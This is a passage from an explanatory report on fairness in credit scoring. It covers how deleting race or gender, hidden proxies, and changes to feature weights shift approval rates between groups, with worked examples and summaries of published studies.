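It did both. Coots and colleagues calculated how approvals and prices would change if the platform switched from the blind model to the aware one. The table gives their figures with the signs reversed to show the effect of deletion. The interest figures are changes in the annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of a loan.

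| Group | Change in approval rate from deletion | Change in average APR from deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers | +3 percentage points | −0.8 points |
| Other racial and ethnic groups | −1 | About 0 |
| Women | −1.5 | About 0 |
| Men | +0.5 | −0.3 |

A lender that looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that deleting race and gender had changed nothing. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The AUC was 0.665 for the blind model and 0.667 for the aware one, a difference well within the margin of error.

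The platform did not share its own risk score, so the blind model is a reconstruction, but returns and defaults on the actual loans support the same conclusion. If a lender judges risk correctly and charges accordingly, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. The annual return was 7.7 per cent on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3 and 8.8 per cent on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 8.3 per cent for men and 9.1 per cent for women. At any given APR, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

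Coots and colleagues tested two other explanations for the profit gaps and found evidence against both. A cautious lender might accept lower returns from safer borrowers, but Black and male borrowers were among the riskiest groups, and the platform aimed for higher returns from them. Those groups might also have been better at shopping around for cheap loans, but similar gaps remained when the researchers simulated a market in which every approved applicant takes the first offer.

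The data on race and gender are weaker because the platform didn't collect them. It estimated race from surnames and places of residence, and gender from first names. Errors in such estimates usually make the groups look more similar than they are, so the true differences could be larger.

Nobody knows why the features miss part of the risk. Coots and colleagues raise the possibility that borrowers with the same income differ in whether relatives and friends can help them through a bad month. That would make *b*A negative for a group with less informal support, even with no prejudice in the model or the repayment data.

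Whether deletion made these loans fairer depends on the standard. Coots and colleagues define discrimination as a price difference that creditworthiness doesn't explain, and by that standard the blind model discriminates against women and in favour of Black borrowers. Judged by acceptance rates, it shifts loans towards Black applicants, which many supporters of deletion would welcome. The harm to women is harder to defend by either standard, because they were less likely to default than the blind model predicted and less likely to get a loan as a result.

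These patterns are probably not limited to one platform. Coots and colleagues cite other recent studies in which consumer credit scores underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women with subprime credit.

### Deleting a bonus

The best-known case in which deletion backfired also concerns women. In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) trained models on the Home Credit data on more than 300,000 borrowers and simulated three legal regimes. The first allowed lenders to collect gender and use it in the model, the second allowed them to collect it but not use it for individual decisions, and the third prohibited both.

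Ovchinnikov reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* that prohibiting the use of gender increased discrimination against women nearly 2.8 times and reduced profits by about 0.25 per cent. Because the loss is so small, a lender would have little commercial reason to notice the problem.

The factor of 2.8 refers to differences in positive predictive value, which normally means the share of accepted applicants who go on to repay. If accepted women repay more often than accepted men, the women probably had to meet a higher standard. This is a different measure from DPR, EOD or AOD, and a ratio doesn't show how large the gap was at the start. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*, a summary from Kelley and Ovchinnikov's university, gives a figure that is easier to interpret. In one of the simulations, letting the model use gender cut women's rejection rates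 by 30 to 50 per cent and left men's unchanged.

Ovchinnikov explains the result with an example that matches the bonus column above. In it, women are better borrowers than men with the same work experience, but have less experience on average. A woman with three years of experience is as good a risk as a man with five, and both deserve a loan, while a man with three years doesn't. Without gender, the model has to treat all applicants with three years alike. Most past borrowers with three years are men, so the model rejects the whole group, including the creditworthy women.

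Deleting a protected attribute changes a minority's average score more than the majority's. With two groups of equal size, as in the earlier example, deleting a one-point bonus lowers group 1's average score by 0.4 and raises the other group's by the same amount. Ovchinnikov puts women's share of past borrowers at about 20 per cent worldwide. If group 1 made up that share of borrowers, its average would fall by 0.69 and the other group's would rise by only 0.17. The smaller effect on the majority fits the simulation in which men's rejection rates stayed the same. Kelley gives the same explanation in Ivey Business School's *An Interview with Stephanie Kelley*, saying that women were more creditworthy but in the minority, and that the model couldn't distinguish some of them from men.

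The formula explains less of the discrimination in the study's machine-learning models. Kelley and colleagues found that omitted-variable bias drove discrimination in statistical models such as logistic regression, while a change in the training procedure caused it in the machine-learning models. Developers and algorithms build and select features that improve the predictions, and some features do so only in combination with gender. Without gender, they leave these features out too. The machine-learning models were still less discriminatory, more accurate and more profitable than the statistical ones.

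Kelley and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict each applicant's gender from the other features. It was right up to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for always guessing "man" in a population that is 80 per cent men. When the lending model used the predicted gender, discrimination fell by almost 70 per cent and profit rose by 0.15 per cent. Much of the information about gender was therefore still in the data after deletion, but ordinary training had not made full use of it. This may explain why the remaining features did not fully replace gender, since even a strong proxy preserves a bonus only if the model learns to use it.

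European insurers had to make a similar deletion after the Test-Achats case of 2011. The Court of Justice of the European Union ended their permission to charge men and women different premiums, with effect from 21 December 2012, and insurers replaced separate rates with unisex rates for new contracts. As expected from the signs, the change worked against young women in car insurance and against men in annuities, which pay an income for life. Young women had paid less for car insurance because their accidents cost insurers less, while men had received more annuity income for the same price because they die younger on average.

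Insurers could still use occupation, mileage and type of car. If men cluster in certain occupations and have higher claims, a model refitted without sex as an input sets higher premiums for those occupations. A woman in a mostly male occupation then pays more because of the men's claims, just as the member of group 0 with short employment was penalized for resembling group 1. The size of the effect on actual premiums is harder to establish because claims costs and competition also changed over these years.

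### Mortgages and the limits of the proxy explanation

Studies of US mortgages suggest that including or excluding race as an input sometimes has little effect on group outcomes. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of mortgage default. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch to machine learning. In the paper's model of the market, the switch also increased the differences in interest rates between groups.

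A flexible model could widen the differences between groups in two ways. It could combine permitted features into a stand-in for race, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation, or it could fit the relationship between those features and default more closely. They attribute the wider differences mainly to the closer fit, and less to triangulation.

This is indirect evidence on deletion, because the main comparison is between two ways of predicting default, not between models with and without race. It also does not establish the sign of *b*A. The extra influence that a flexible model recovers through proxies is roughly *b*A times the increase in *R*². That product is small if race predicts little beyond the other features, or if the flexible model infers race hardly better than the traditional one.

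Blattner and Nelson (2021) find in *How Costly is Noise?* that credit scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups, mainly because of the data, for example "thin" files with few past loans. The exclusion of protected attributes from the models plays little part, and adding race back would not give anyone a longer credit history. The penalty or bonus in the formula shifts a whole group's average score, whereas noise makes it harder to tell the good risks in the group from the bad ones.

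### When one weight can't describe a group

So far, the attribute has added or subtracted the same amount for every member of a group, but it can also change what another feature means. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, retell an example from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues. In a minority group, the most talented people go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance. In the rest of the population, the reverse is true. An employer who ignores group membership and looks for a background in finance will hire the less talented members of the minority.

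Suppose *X* measures involvement in finance and has the same bell-shaped distribution, centred on zero, in both groups. Talent equals *X* in the majority and −*X* in the minority, which makes up 10 per cent of the population. A regression that omits group membership gives *X* a weight of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so it ranks the members of the minority in reverse order of talent.

The average score gap is zero before and after the deletion. The acceptance rates are also equal, so DPR is 1. EOD would reveal the problem, because the model rejects talented members of the minority and accepts talented members of the majority. Averaging the attribute out doesn't help, since the average of the two weights is again 0.8. Only a model that uses the group when scoring can rank the minority correctly.

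Deletion can also change the order within a group in a less extreme way. Suppose the employment example has a second feature with a weight of 1 and no correlation with employment length or group membership. One member of group 1 has values of 4 for employment and 3.1 for the new feature, and another has 5 and 2. With the attribute in the model, the first has the higher total, 7.1 against 7.0. When the penalty is deleted, the weight on employment rises to 1.2 and the order reverses, 7.9 against 8.0. The penalty was the same for both applicants, so removing it should not have changed their order.

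Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that an institution that wants to accept more people from a disadvantaged group should change how it uses its predictions, but not how it makes them. A college could train the most accurate model available, with race included, and then set a different admission threshold for each group. In their college admissions example, including race could improve both equity and efficiency.

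The sign of *b*A doesn't decide the outcome when the college sets a separate threshold for each group. If including race lowers a group's predicted grades, the group's own threshold can undo that shift completely. Including race also improves the ranking within each group, so the college can admit as many students from the group as before, or more, and choose them more accurately. A college that uses one threshold for everyone can't undo the shift this way, so the sign of *b*A still matters there.

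### Objections to putting the attribute back

These results support letting models use protected attributes, at least in training. Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, warns against doing so too quickly. In MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019), Selbst said that permission to use race and gender would let bad actors discriminate in ways that are very hard to police. Selbst also worried about harm to trans and nonbinary people, whom a model with two genders doesn't describe.

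Averaging partly answers the objection about policing, because the scoring formula has no term that varies with the protected attribute, and an inspector can check this as easily as a list of inputs. But someone still has to collect the attribute for training, and a lender could misuse those records. Averaging also can't match the results of Kelley's simulations or Kleinberg's thresholds, which relied on treating applicants differently according to their actual or predicted group.

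Keeping the attribute out of scoring doesn't necessarily keep such treatment out either. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, study models that must give two groups the same distribution of scores without seeing which group a person belongs to. Under this condition, the most accurate model implicitly infers the group from the remaining features. It uses the quantity

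Δ(*x*) = P(group 1 | *x*) / *p*₁ − P(group 0 | *x*) / *p*₀

where the numerators are the probabilities that someone with features *x* belongs to each group, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the groups' shares of the population. If the features give no clue, Δ is zero and the person keeps the original score. Otherwise the adjustment depends both on that score and on how typical the person's features are of one group.

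A simpler approach is to predict each person's group and apply a correction designed for the true group. The researchers found that this generally fails to make the distributions equal. Their own method aligned the groups much better in a simulated example, and it matched or outperformed earlier methods on data about law students and about crime in US communities. But it works by adjusting people's scores according to the group they resemble. If a user deletes nationality because they think it should play no part in a credit decision, and then asks for equal scores, they get a model that depends on signs of nationality by design.

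## How much protected information do the remaining features carry?

The better the remaining features predict a deleted attribute, the more of its influence remains after the deletion. A loan model can have dozens of features, and it is hard to tell from their names how well they predict the attribute together.

### Simple and complex proxies

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between simple proxies, which are single features that reveal the protected attribute, and complex proxies, which are sets of features that reveal it only in combination.

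In Adult, a data set of 48,842 people drawn from the 1994 US census, each person's relationship to the householder is a simple proxy for sex. Of the 19,716 people listed as husbands, all but one are men, and of the 2,331 wives, all but three are women. Other values reveal much less. "Not in family", for instance, covers 6,713 men and 5,870 women.

A single figure for the whole feature doesn't show this pattern. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For relationship and sex it is 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, which looks modest even though relationship reveals the sex of 45 per cent of the people in the data.

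The researchers' example of a complex proxy is a boys' school that began to admit girls. Suppose 300 loan applicants attended it, 60 of them before the change, and half of the other 240 are women. Men then make up 60 per cent of the former pupils, so the school is a weak clue to sex, and age may be no clue. But a former pupil too old to have had female classmates is certainly a man. A decision tree can identify these men with one split on school and another on age. Someone who checks the features one at a time would probably approve both.

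Weerts and colleagues also distinguish between proxy capacity, how well a feature can reveal the protected attribute, and proxy use, whether the model's predictions depend on that feature. A revealing feature may go unused because it doesn't help predict repayment, or because another feature predicts repayment better. The tests below measure capacity. A lender can run them before training a loan model, but they don't show how the model will use the information.

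### Predicting the protected attribute from the other features

One way to measure how much protected information the features carry together is to train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from them. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) does this and reports the classifier's AUC, which is the probability that a random member of one group gets a higher score than a random member of the other. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the earlier employment example, the AUC is 0.76 because in 76 per cent of pairs with one person from each group, the person from group 0 has been in the job longer.

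AUC differs from accuracy, the share of correct predictions. If 97 per cent of applicants are citizens, a classifier that always predicts "citizen" has an accuracy of 97 per cent but an AUC of 0.5.

The result also depends on the type of classifier. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type as the lender's loan model, so that the test can detect the same patterns. Ceccon and colleagues report logistic regression results for their tabular data. A plain logistic regression adds up each feature's separate contribution and can't represent a combination such as "this school and over this age", so their figures may understate how much protected information XGBoost could detect.

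### What strong proxies did to group gaps

To strengthen the proxies, Ceccon and colleagues added a feature equal to the protected attribute plus random noise, then reduced the noise until the feature was an exact copy. They did this to check the measure, and the AUC rose as expected. To weaken the proxies, they repeatedly removed the feature most correlated with the attribute and retrained the classifier until it did no better than guessing.

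They combined the weakening with biased labels, which are recorded outcomes that are wrong more often for one group. In the training data, they changed some or all of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes to bad. They did not change the test data, so the EOD below compares each model's decisions with the original outcomes. The table gives averages over ten training runs, with all the original features in place.

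| Data and protected attribute | AUC for the attribute | EOD, original labels | EOD, 20% of good outcomes changed | EOD, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult (incomes), marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime in US communities, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult (incomes), sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin photographs, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
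| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Reoffending, ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| US census employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Strong proxies did not create a large gap by themselves. The X-rays revealed sex almost perfectly, yet the EOD was only 0.01 with the original labels. It rose to 0.48 when the researchers changed all the positive labels for women. In the employment data, where the proxies were weak, the same change raised the EOD only from 0.05 to 0.09, an increase that could be due to chance.

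A model can reproduce a bias against a group only if the features identify the group's members. Suppose 60 per cent of applicants with a certain profile repay in each group, and the disadvantaged group makes up 20 per cent of these applicants. The data wrongly record every repayment in that group as a default. If the features include a perfect proxy for group membership, the model predicts a 60 per cent chance of repayment for the advantaged group and zero for the disadvantaged group. If they include no proxy, it predicts 0.8 × 60 = 48 per cent for every applicant with this profile. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, removing the proxy closes the gap between the groups because the lender then rejects all of these applicants. Ceccon and colleagues saw a milder version in the employment data, where the biased labels lowered the true positive rate of both groups.

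The removal experiment is better evidence than the table, whose rows differ in many ways besides their proxies. In Adult, the more proxies for sex the researchers removed, the less the EOD rose as they changed more labels. The effect was weaker in the employment data, which had little proxy information to remove. Some of the removed features presumably also helped predict the outcome, so part of the change may come from the models becoming less accurate.

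The German credit row is the closest to this report's subject but one of the least certain. The test set had only about 100 people, and the EOD with the original labels averaged 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.13. Only the increase to 0.25 was statistically clear. Still, the experiment suggests that deleting a protected attribute is least likely to be enough when past decisions serve as the recorded outcome, the people who made them were biased, and the other features identify the group well.

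### A test for small pockets

A feature can reveal little about people's protected attributes on average and still fully reveal them for a few people. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test for this. Sharma works at Upstart, a US lending platform that funded the research and has patent applications pending on some of the methods.

The test divides a numerical feature into ranges, for example tenths of the applicants, and finds the protected group's share in each. For a categorical feature such as occupation, it uses the separate values. It flags the feature if the largest share reaches the threshold

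*T* = *Bp* / (1 − *p* + *Bp*)

where *p* is the group's share of all applicants and *B* is the strength of evidence required. With *B* = 19, a range or value reaches the threshold if it is 19 times as common among members of the group as among everyone else. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of membership, *p* / (1 − *p*), by *B* and converts the result back into a probability.

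For a group that makes up half of all applicants, *T* is 9.5 / (0.5 + 9.5) = 0.95. For a group that makes up 3 per cent, it is 0.57 / (0.97 + 0.57) = 0.37. The threshold has to be lower for small groups because a fixed one would hardly ever protect them. If the lender set the threshold at 95 per cent for every group, a feature value would have to be about 614 times as common in the 3 per cent group as outside it to reach it.

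Sharma simulated a group that made up 20 per cent of the population and concentrated its members in one tenth of a feature's range, near the middle. The correlation between the feature and group membership was 0.02 and the AUC was 0.52, so both measures missed the concentration almost entirely. That AUC came from ranking people by the feature's raw value, whereas a classifier that learned where the group was concentrated would reach about 0.70. Rare values are harder to detect. If a yes-or-no feature is just as revealing but applies to only 1 per cent of people, even the best possible classifier has an AUC of about 0.52.

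In the Adult data set, the two approaches can give very different results for the same feature. Only 242 people are domestic workers in private households, but 94 per cent of them are women, compared with 33 per cent of the whole data set. The test flags this occupation at *B* = 19, although its AUC for sex is 0.50. It doesn't flag being married and living with a civilian spouse, which has an AUC of 0.73. That feature applies to 22,379 people, 89 per cent of them men. A model could infer much more about sex from marriage than from domestic work because marriage applies to so many more people.

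Employment length in the earlier example would also count as acceptable, although it preserved a fifth of the deleted penalty. Among the 10 per cent of applicants with the shortest employment, 87 per cent belong to group 1, which is below the threshold of 95 per cent.

The lender also chooses *B*, and the result can depend on that choice. In Californian census data, Sharma tested education as a proxy for the category "some other race", which made up 11.7 per cent of the people. Among those without a high-school diploma, the group's share was at least 29 per cent, allowing for sampling error. The threshold is 28 per cent at *B* = 3, so the test flagged education. At *B* = 19 the threshold would be 72 per cent, and education would pass easily. Sharma suggests using features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, to help set *B*. This makes the test consistent with current practice,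 but the test then also allows whatever proxy information reviewers already accept.

Lenders often don't know applicants' race and estimate it from names and addresses, which makes the group look less concentrated in these pockets than it is. If the estimate gives every member of the group a 0.9 probability of belonging to it and everyone else 0.1, a range in which the group's true share is 95 per cent appears to have a share of 86 per cent. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate. That correction fails when the feature under test, such as a postcode, is also an input to the estimate.

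The test examines one feature at a time, so it misses complex proxies, as Sharma acknowledges. Passing it is therefore no evidence that the features are uninformative about protected attributes when combined. The paper also offers a way to adjust a flagged feature instead of deleting it.

### Measured links in loan data

The German credit data contain 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975 and appear in many fairness studies. Of the protected attributes, age has the best-established link to the other features. Ceccon and colleagues predicted whether applicants were 25 or younger with an AUC of 0.79, using features that included housing and employment length. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists the top category for employment length as seven years or more with the current employer. Few people of 25 can have reached it, so some link to age is unavoidable.

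The evidence on sex is weaker. *South German Credit* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2019), a corrected version of the data, warns that sex can't be recovered, because the original field combines it with marital status and gives single men the same code as women who are or have been married. This casts doubt on the comparison in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2022), which counted 310 women and 690 men in these data and found that the women were younger, owned homes less often and had shorter employment.

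The 310 "women" therefore probably include many single men. Single men tend to be young and to rent, so the reported links between sex, age and housing may partly reflect being single. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) found a direct connection between sex and age after splitting the same field into two, and the same doubt applies to that finding.

The estimates in *Fair Credit Scorer through Bayesian Approach* (Zhao, 2023) give little support to its claim that age and sex are highly correlated with having a job and owning a home. The 90 per cent interval for the effect of sex on home ownership runs from −1.73 to 1.55, almost exactly the range that Zhao assumed before fitting the model to data. The interval for age runs from −0.04 to 2.17, which suggests that older people own homes more often but narrowly includes zero.

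The coding error may also explain a complex proxy. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems*, simplified the German data to yes-or-no features and found no woman who was both single and borrowing to buy a car. Anyone in the data with both characteristics was therefore a man, so a decision based on both could depend on sex without using it directly. This reasoning is valid, but the pattern may not hold for the actual borrowers because the codes are faulty.

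Hurlin and colleagues trained six types of model with and without a gender column, then tested whether the two groups received good ratings at different rates. With the column, all six models showed a statistically significant difference. Without it, only the neural network still did (p = 0.0067). No single feature was strongly associated with both gender and default, so the network presumably combined several weaker ones. A significant difference also reappeared in the decision tree when the researchers changed its training settings. So whatever the gender column really measures, the remaining features can act as a proxy for it or not depending on the model and how it is trained.

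The German data have no field for income, only the loan instalments as a percentage of disposable income. *Societal biases reinforcement through machine learning* (2020) found that women earned less than men on average in a different set of 597 loan applications, 113 of them from women. The accuracy of Kelley and colleagues' gender classifier indicates that the Home Credit features together reveal a good deal about gender, but it doesn't show how much of that comes from income.

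### Names, colleges and wording

Free text, such as a letter explaining why someone needs a loan, gives a model many more clues about protected attributes. Even after the field for sex is deleted, an applicant's first name often reveals their sex, and the name of a college can reveal sex or religion.

Weak clues also add up quickly. Suppose a group makes up 20 per cent of applicants, and three phrases are each three times as common in its letters as in other people's. One phrase raises the probability of membership from 20 to 43 per cent. This is below Sharma's threshold of 83 per cent for a group of this size at *B* = 19, so each phrase would pass the test separately. If the phrases occur independently within each group, a letter with all three has a probability of 87 per cent, which is above the threshold.

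Some of these clues are easy to test. Weerts and colleagues note that an auditor could change the word "women's" in a CV and score the CV again to detect a model that marks down CVs containing that word. Writing style is much harder to test, because it is hard to write a second letter that differs only in how male or female it sounds.

Language models respond to such clues even when nobody states the group. Sharma's review cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that language models assigned worse outcomes to speakers of African American English based on dialect alone. Kondapally and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of bias increases when a model compares texts in different dialects side by side, which matters for any lender or employer that uses a model to rank applicants against each other. Anthis and colleagues (2025) argue that general-purpose language models can't satisfy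 strict definitions of fairness, including unawareness, partly because they can infer group membership from the text they are given.

A user who wants to remove this influence has no feature to delete, since the same words convey both the dialect and the reason for the loan. Sharma suggests that a separate classifier could estimate group membership from the text and send revealing passages to be rewritten, for example in standard English. But researchers have done little to test whether this preserves the applicant's meaning.

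## What happens when the weight of income, housing or employment length is changed?

Raising the weight of a feature on which a group is behind can bring that group's acceptance rate closer to everyone else's, and deleting the feature can push the rates further apart. The effect depends on how far apart the groups are on that feature compared with the other features in the score, and on how much the feature varies within each group.

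### From score gaps to acceptance rates

In a linear score, the gap between two groups' average scores is the sum of each weight times the groups' average difference on that feature:

*D* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j*, and *d*ⱼ is how far group 1 is behind group 0 on it. If group 1 is ahead, *d*ⱼ is negative. In the small loan model at the start, income had a weight of 0.5 per thousand euros, so a group that earns 400 euros a month less on average would be 0.2 points behind because of income.

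*D* doesn't determine acceptance rates by itself. If a lender doubles every weight and the cut-off, *D* doubles too, but the same people get loans. Acceptance rates depend on *D*/σ, the standardised gap, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores within each group (assumed to be the same in both). Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, the groups are equally large and the lender accepts half of all applicants. The cut-off then lies midway between the two averages, and the acceptance rates are

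Φ(*D*/2σ) for group 0 and Φ(−*D*/2σ) for group 1

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations from its centre. A standardised gap of 0.5, for example, gives rates of 60 and 40 per cent.

Suppose the score has two features, income and employment length. Within each group, the two are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. Group 1's average is 0.8 lower on income and 0.2 lower on employment length.

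| Weights (income, employment) | Score gap *D* | Spread σ | *D*/σ | Acceptance, groups 0 and 1 | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 0.707 | 64% and 36% | 0.57 |
| 2, 1 (income doubled) | 1.8 | 2.24 | 0.805 | 66% and 34% | 0.52 |
| 1, 2 (employment doubled) | 1.2 | 2.24 | 0.537 | 61% and 39% | 0.65 |
| 1, 0 (employment deleted) | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 66% and 34% | 0.53 |
| 0, 1 (income deleted) | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.200 | 54% and 46% | 0.85 |

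Doubling the weight of employment length increases the gap in average scores from 1.0 to 1.2, because group 1 is behind on employment too. But the acceptance rates move closer together, because the ranking now depends more on a feature on which the groups overlap almost completely. Deleting employment length shrinks the gap in average scores to 0.8 but moves the acceptance rates further apart, lowering the DPR from 0.57 to 0.53. A user who deleted employment length because it is a proxy, and then checked only the average scores, would wrongly conclude that acceptance had become more equal.

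### When a higher weight widens the gap

Suppose a user raises *w*ⱼ by a tiny amount ε. The score gap grows by ε*d*ⱼ, a proportional increase of ε*d*ⱼ/*D*. The spread changes as well. If *c*ⱼ is the covariance between feature *j* and the whole score within a group, the variance σ² grows by 2ε*c*ⱼ, so σ grows by the proportion ε*c*ⱼ/σ². (In matrix notation, *c*ⱼ is entry *j* of *Sw*, where *S* is the features' within-group covariance matrix and *w* is the list of weights.) The standardised gap widens if *D* grows proportionally faster than σ:

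*d*ⱼ/*D* > *c*ⱼ/σ²

If *w*ⱼ is positive, multiplying both sides of the condition by it turns the left side into the feature's share of the score gap and the right side into its share of the score variance. Each set of shares adds up to 100 per cent across the features. Raising a weight therefore widens the gap if the feature accounts for a larger share of the gap than of the variance.

With equal weights, income and employment length each account for 50 per cent of the variance, but income accounts for 80 per cent of the gap and employment length for 20 per cent. Raising the weight of income therefore widens the gap, while raising the weight of employment length narrows it.

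These shares change as the weights change, so the same slider can have opposite effects from different starting points. When income has four times the weight of employment length, it accounts for 94 per cent of both the gap and the variance. The standardised gap then reaches its maximum of 0.825, and the DPR is 0.515. Raising or lowering the weight of income from there narrows the standardised gap slightly.

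The rule for small weight changes doesn't cover deleting a feature, but in this example we can directly compare the gap with and without it. If the weights start equal, deleting employment length widens the standardised gap when group 1's shortfall on it is less than 41 per cent (√2 − 1) of its shortfall on income. Here it is 25 per cent, so deletion widens the gap. If group 1's shortfall on employment length were 0.5 instead of 0.2, deletion would narrow the standardised gap from 0.92 to 0.80.

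Reweighting also has limits. To reach a DPR of 0.8 in this example, a user would have to give employment length about ten times the weight of income, so the lender would almost ignore income.

Hiring researchers have used the same arithmetic to combine predictors of job performance. If one predictor has a standardised gap of 1.0 and another has none, and the two are uncorrelated and equally weighted, the combined score has a gap of 0.71. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, report that many of their colleagues expect the gap to be halfway between those of the two predictors, which would be 0.5. Adding a third, fourth and fifth predictor with no gap lowers the figure from 0.71 to 0.58, 0.50 and 0.45, so each addition reduces the gap by less than the one before. *Adverse Impact and Predictive Efficiency of Various Predictor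 Combinations* (1997) similarly found that adding low-gap predictors to an ability measure with a large gap substantially reduced the group difference, but that most combinations still had hiring ratios below 0.8.

### If the cut-off stays fixed

So far the lender has accepted half the applicants. With a fixed cut-off, changing a weight also changes the number of loans, which can hide the effect on the groups. Suppose both features average 3 across all applicants, so that with equal weights a cut-off of 6 accepts half of them.

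| Change | Accepted at the old cut-off | DPR at the old cut-off | DPR if half are accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Income doubled | 89% | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Employment doubled | 90% | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Employment deleted | 0.2% | 0.07 | 0.53 |

Doubling the weight of income raises the DPR above 0.8, almost entirely because the model now accepts nearly everyone. Rejections become less equal, however. The model rejects 4 per cent of group 0 and 17 per cent of group 1, so a member of group 1 is about four times as likely to be rejected, compared with 1.8 times before the change.

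Sackett and colleagues tabulate the ratio of acceptance rates (DPR) by the standardised gap between the groups' scores and the majority's acceptance rate. With a gap of 0.5, the ratio is 0.20 if the majority's rate is 1 per cent, 0.62 if it is 50 per cent and 0.98 if it is 99 per cent. DPR can therefore be used to compare two sets of weights only if about the same number of people are accepted under each.

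### Correlated features and retraining

People with long employment may tend to have higher incomes. Or the correlation may be negative, for example if people get pay rises by changing employers often. The next table repeats the worked example with three correlations within each group. The lender again accepts half of all applicants.

| Correlation | DPR, equal weights | Income doubled | Employment doubled | Employment deleted |
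|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

When the two features are positively correlated, they spread out the scores within each group, so the same score gap separates the groups less. When the correlation is negative, the features partly cancel out, which narrows the spread and makes the same gap separate the groups more. Deleting employment length therefore lowers the DPR from 0.63 to 0.53 in the last row, where the correlation is positive, but raises it from 0.45 to 0.53 in the first, where it is negative. A user can't tell from the group averages alone which case applies.

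Retraining an ordinary linear model undoes any rescaling, so the gap returns to its old value. After a deletion, retraining shifts weight to correlated features. In the two-feature example, however, deletion gives the same result with or without retraining, because only income remains and any positive weight on it gives the same ranking.

Suppose the score also includes a measure of housing status. Group 1 is behind by 0.6 on it, and within each group it has a correlation of 0.5 with employment length and none with income. All three features predict repayment equally well, so they start with equal weights, and the DPR is 0.53. Deleting employment length without retraining lowers the DPR to 0.45. Retraining then raises the weight of housing from 1 to 1.49 and hardly changes the weight of income, which raises the DPR to 0.47. The DPR rises because group 1 is less far behind on housing than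 on income. If housing had the larger gap, giving it more weight would make the acceptance rates less equal.

### Experiments with credit data

Published experiments mostly remove whole features instead of changing their weights, and there is little evidence on income, housing or employment length in particular. Ceccon and colleagues, for example, removed the strongest proxies, whichever features those were.

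Hurlin and colleagues looked for the features responsible for unequal treatment in the German credit data. They started with a decision tree that didn't use gender but gave good ratings to men and women at significantly different rates (p = 0.02). Taking one feature at a time, they gave all applicants the same value for it and repeated the test without changing the tree. This could make the difference statistically insignificant for six features: loan duration, credit history, loan purpose, savings, current account status and whether the applicant had a telephone.

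Housing and employment length were not among the six features, although the women in these data owned homes less often and had shorter employment. A difference in group averages does not by itself make a feature responsible for a gap, because the model may hardly use that feature. The telephone field had little correlation with gender or default, but neutralising it alone removed the significant difference.

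The researchers compared this method with deleting the feature and retraining. Where several fixed values worked, the table shows the one with the highest AUC. The original tree had an AUC of 0.839.

| Feature | p-value, deleted and retrained | AUC | p-value, same value for everyone | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 0.10 | 0.838 | 0.52 | 0.833 |
| Credit history | 0.046 | 0.834 | 0.36 | 0.810 |
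| Loan duration | 0.65 | 0.802 | 0.43 | 0.741 |
| Loan purpose | 0.03 | 0.780 | 0.09 | 0.822 |
| Savings | 0.03 | 0.713 | 0.52 | 0.821 |
| Current account | 0.99 | 0.673 | 0.07 | 0.742 |

After three of the six deletions, the retrained tree still treated the groups significantly differently. Hurlin and colleagues attribute this to features correlated with the deleted one taking its place. They prefer fixing the feature's value to deleting it and retraining, partly because they think fixing loses less accuracy. But in their results, retraining gave the higher AUC for three features (telephone, credit history and loan duration), and fixing the value gave the higher AUC for the other three.

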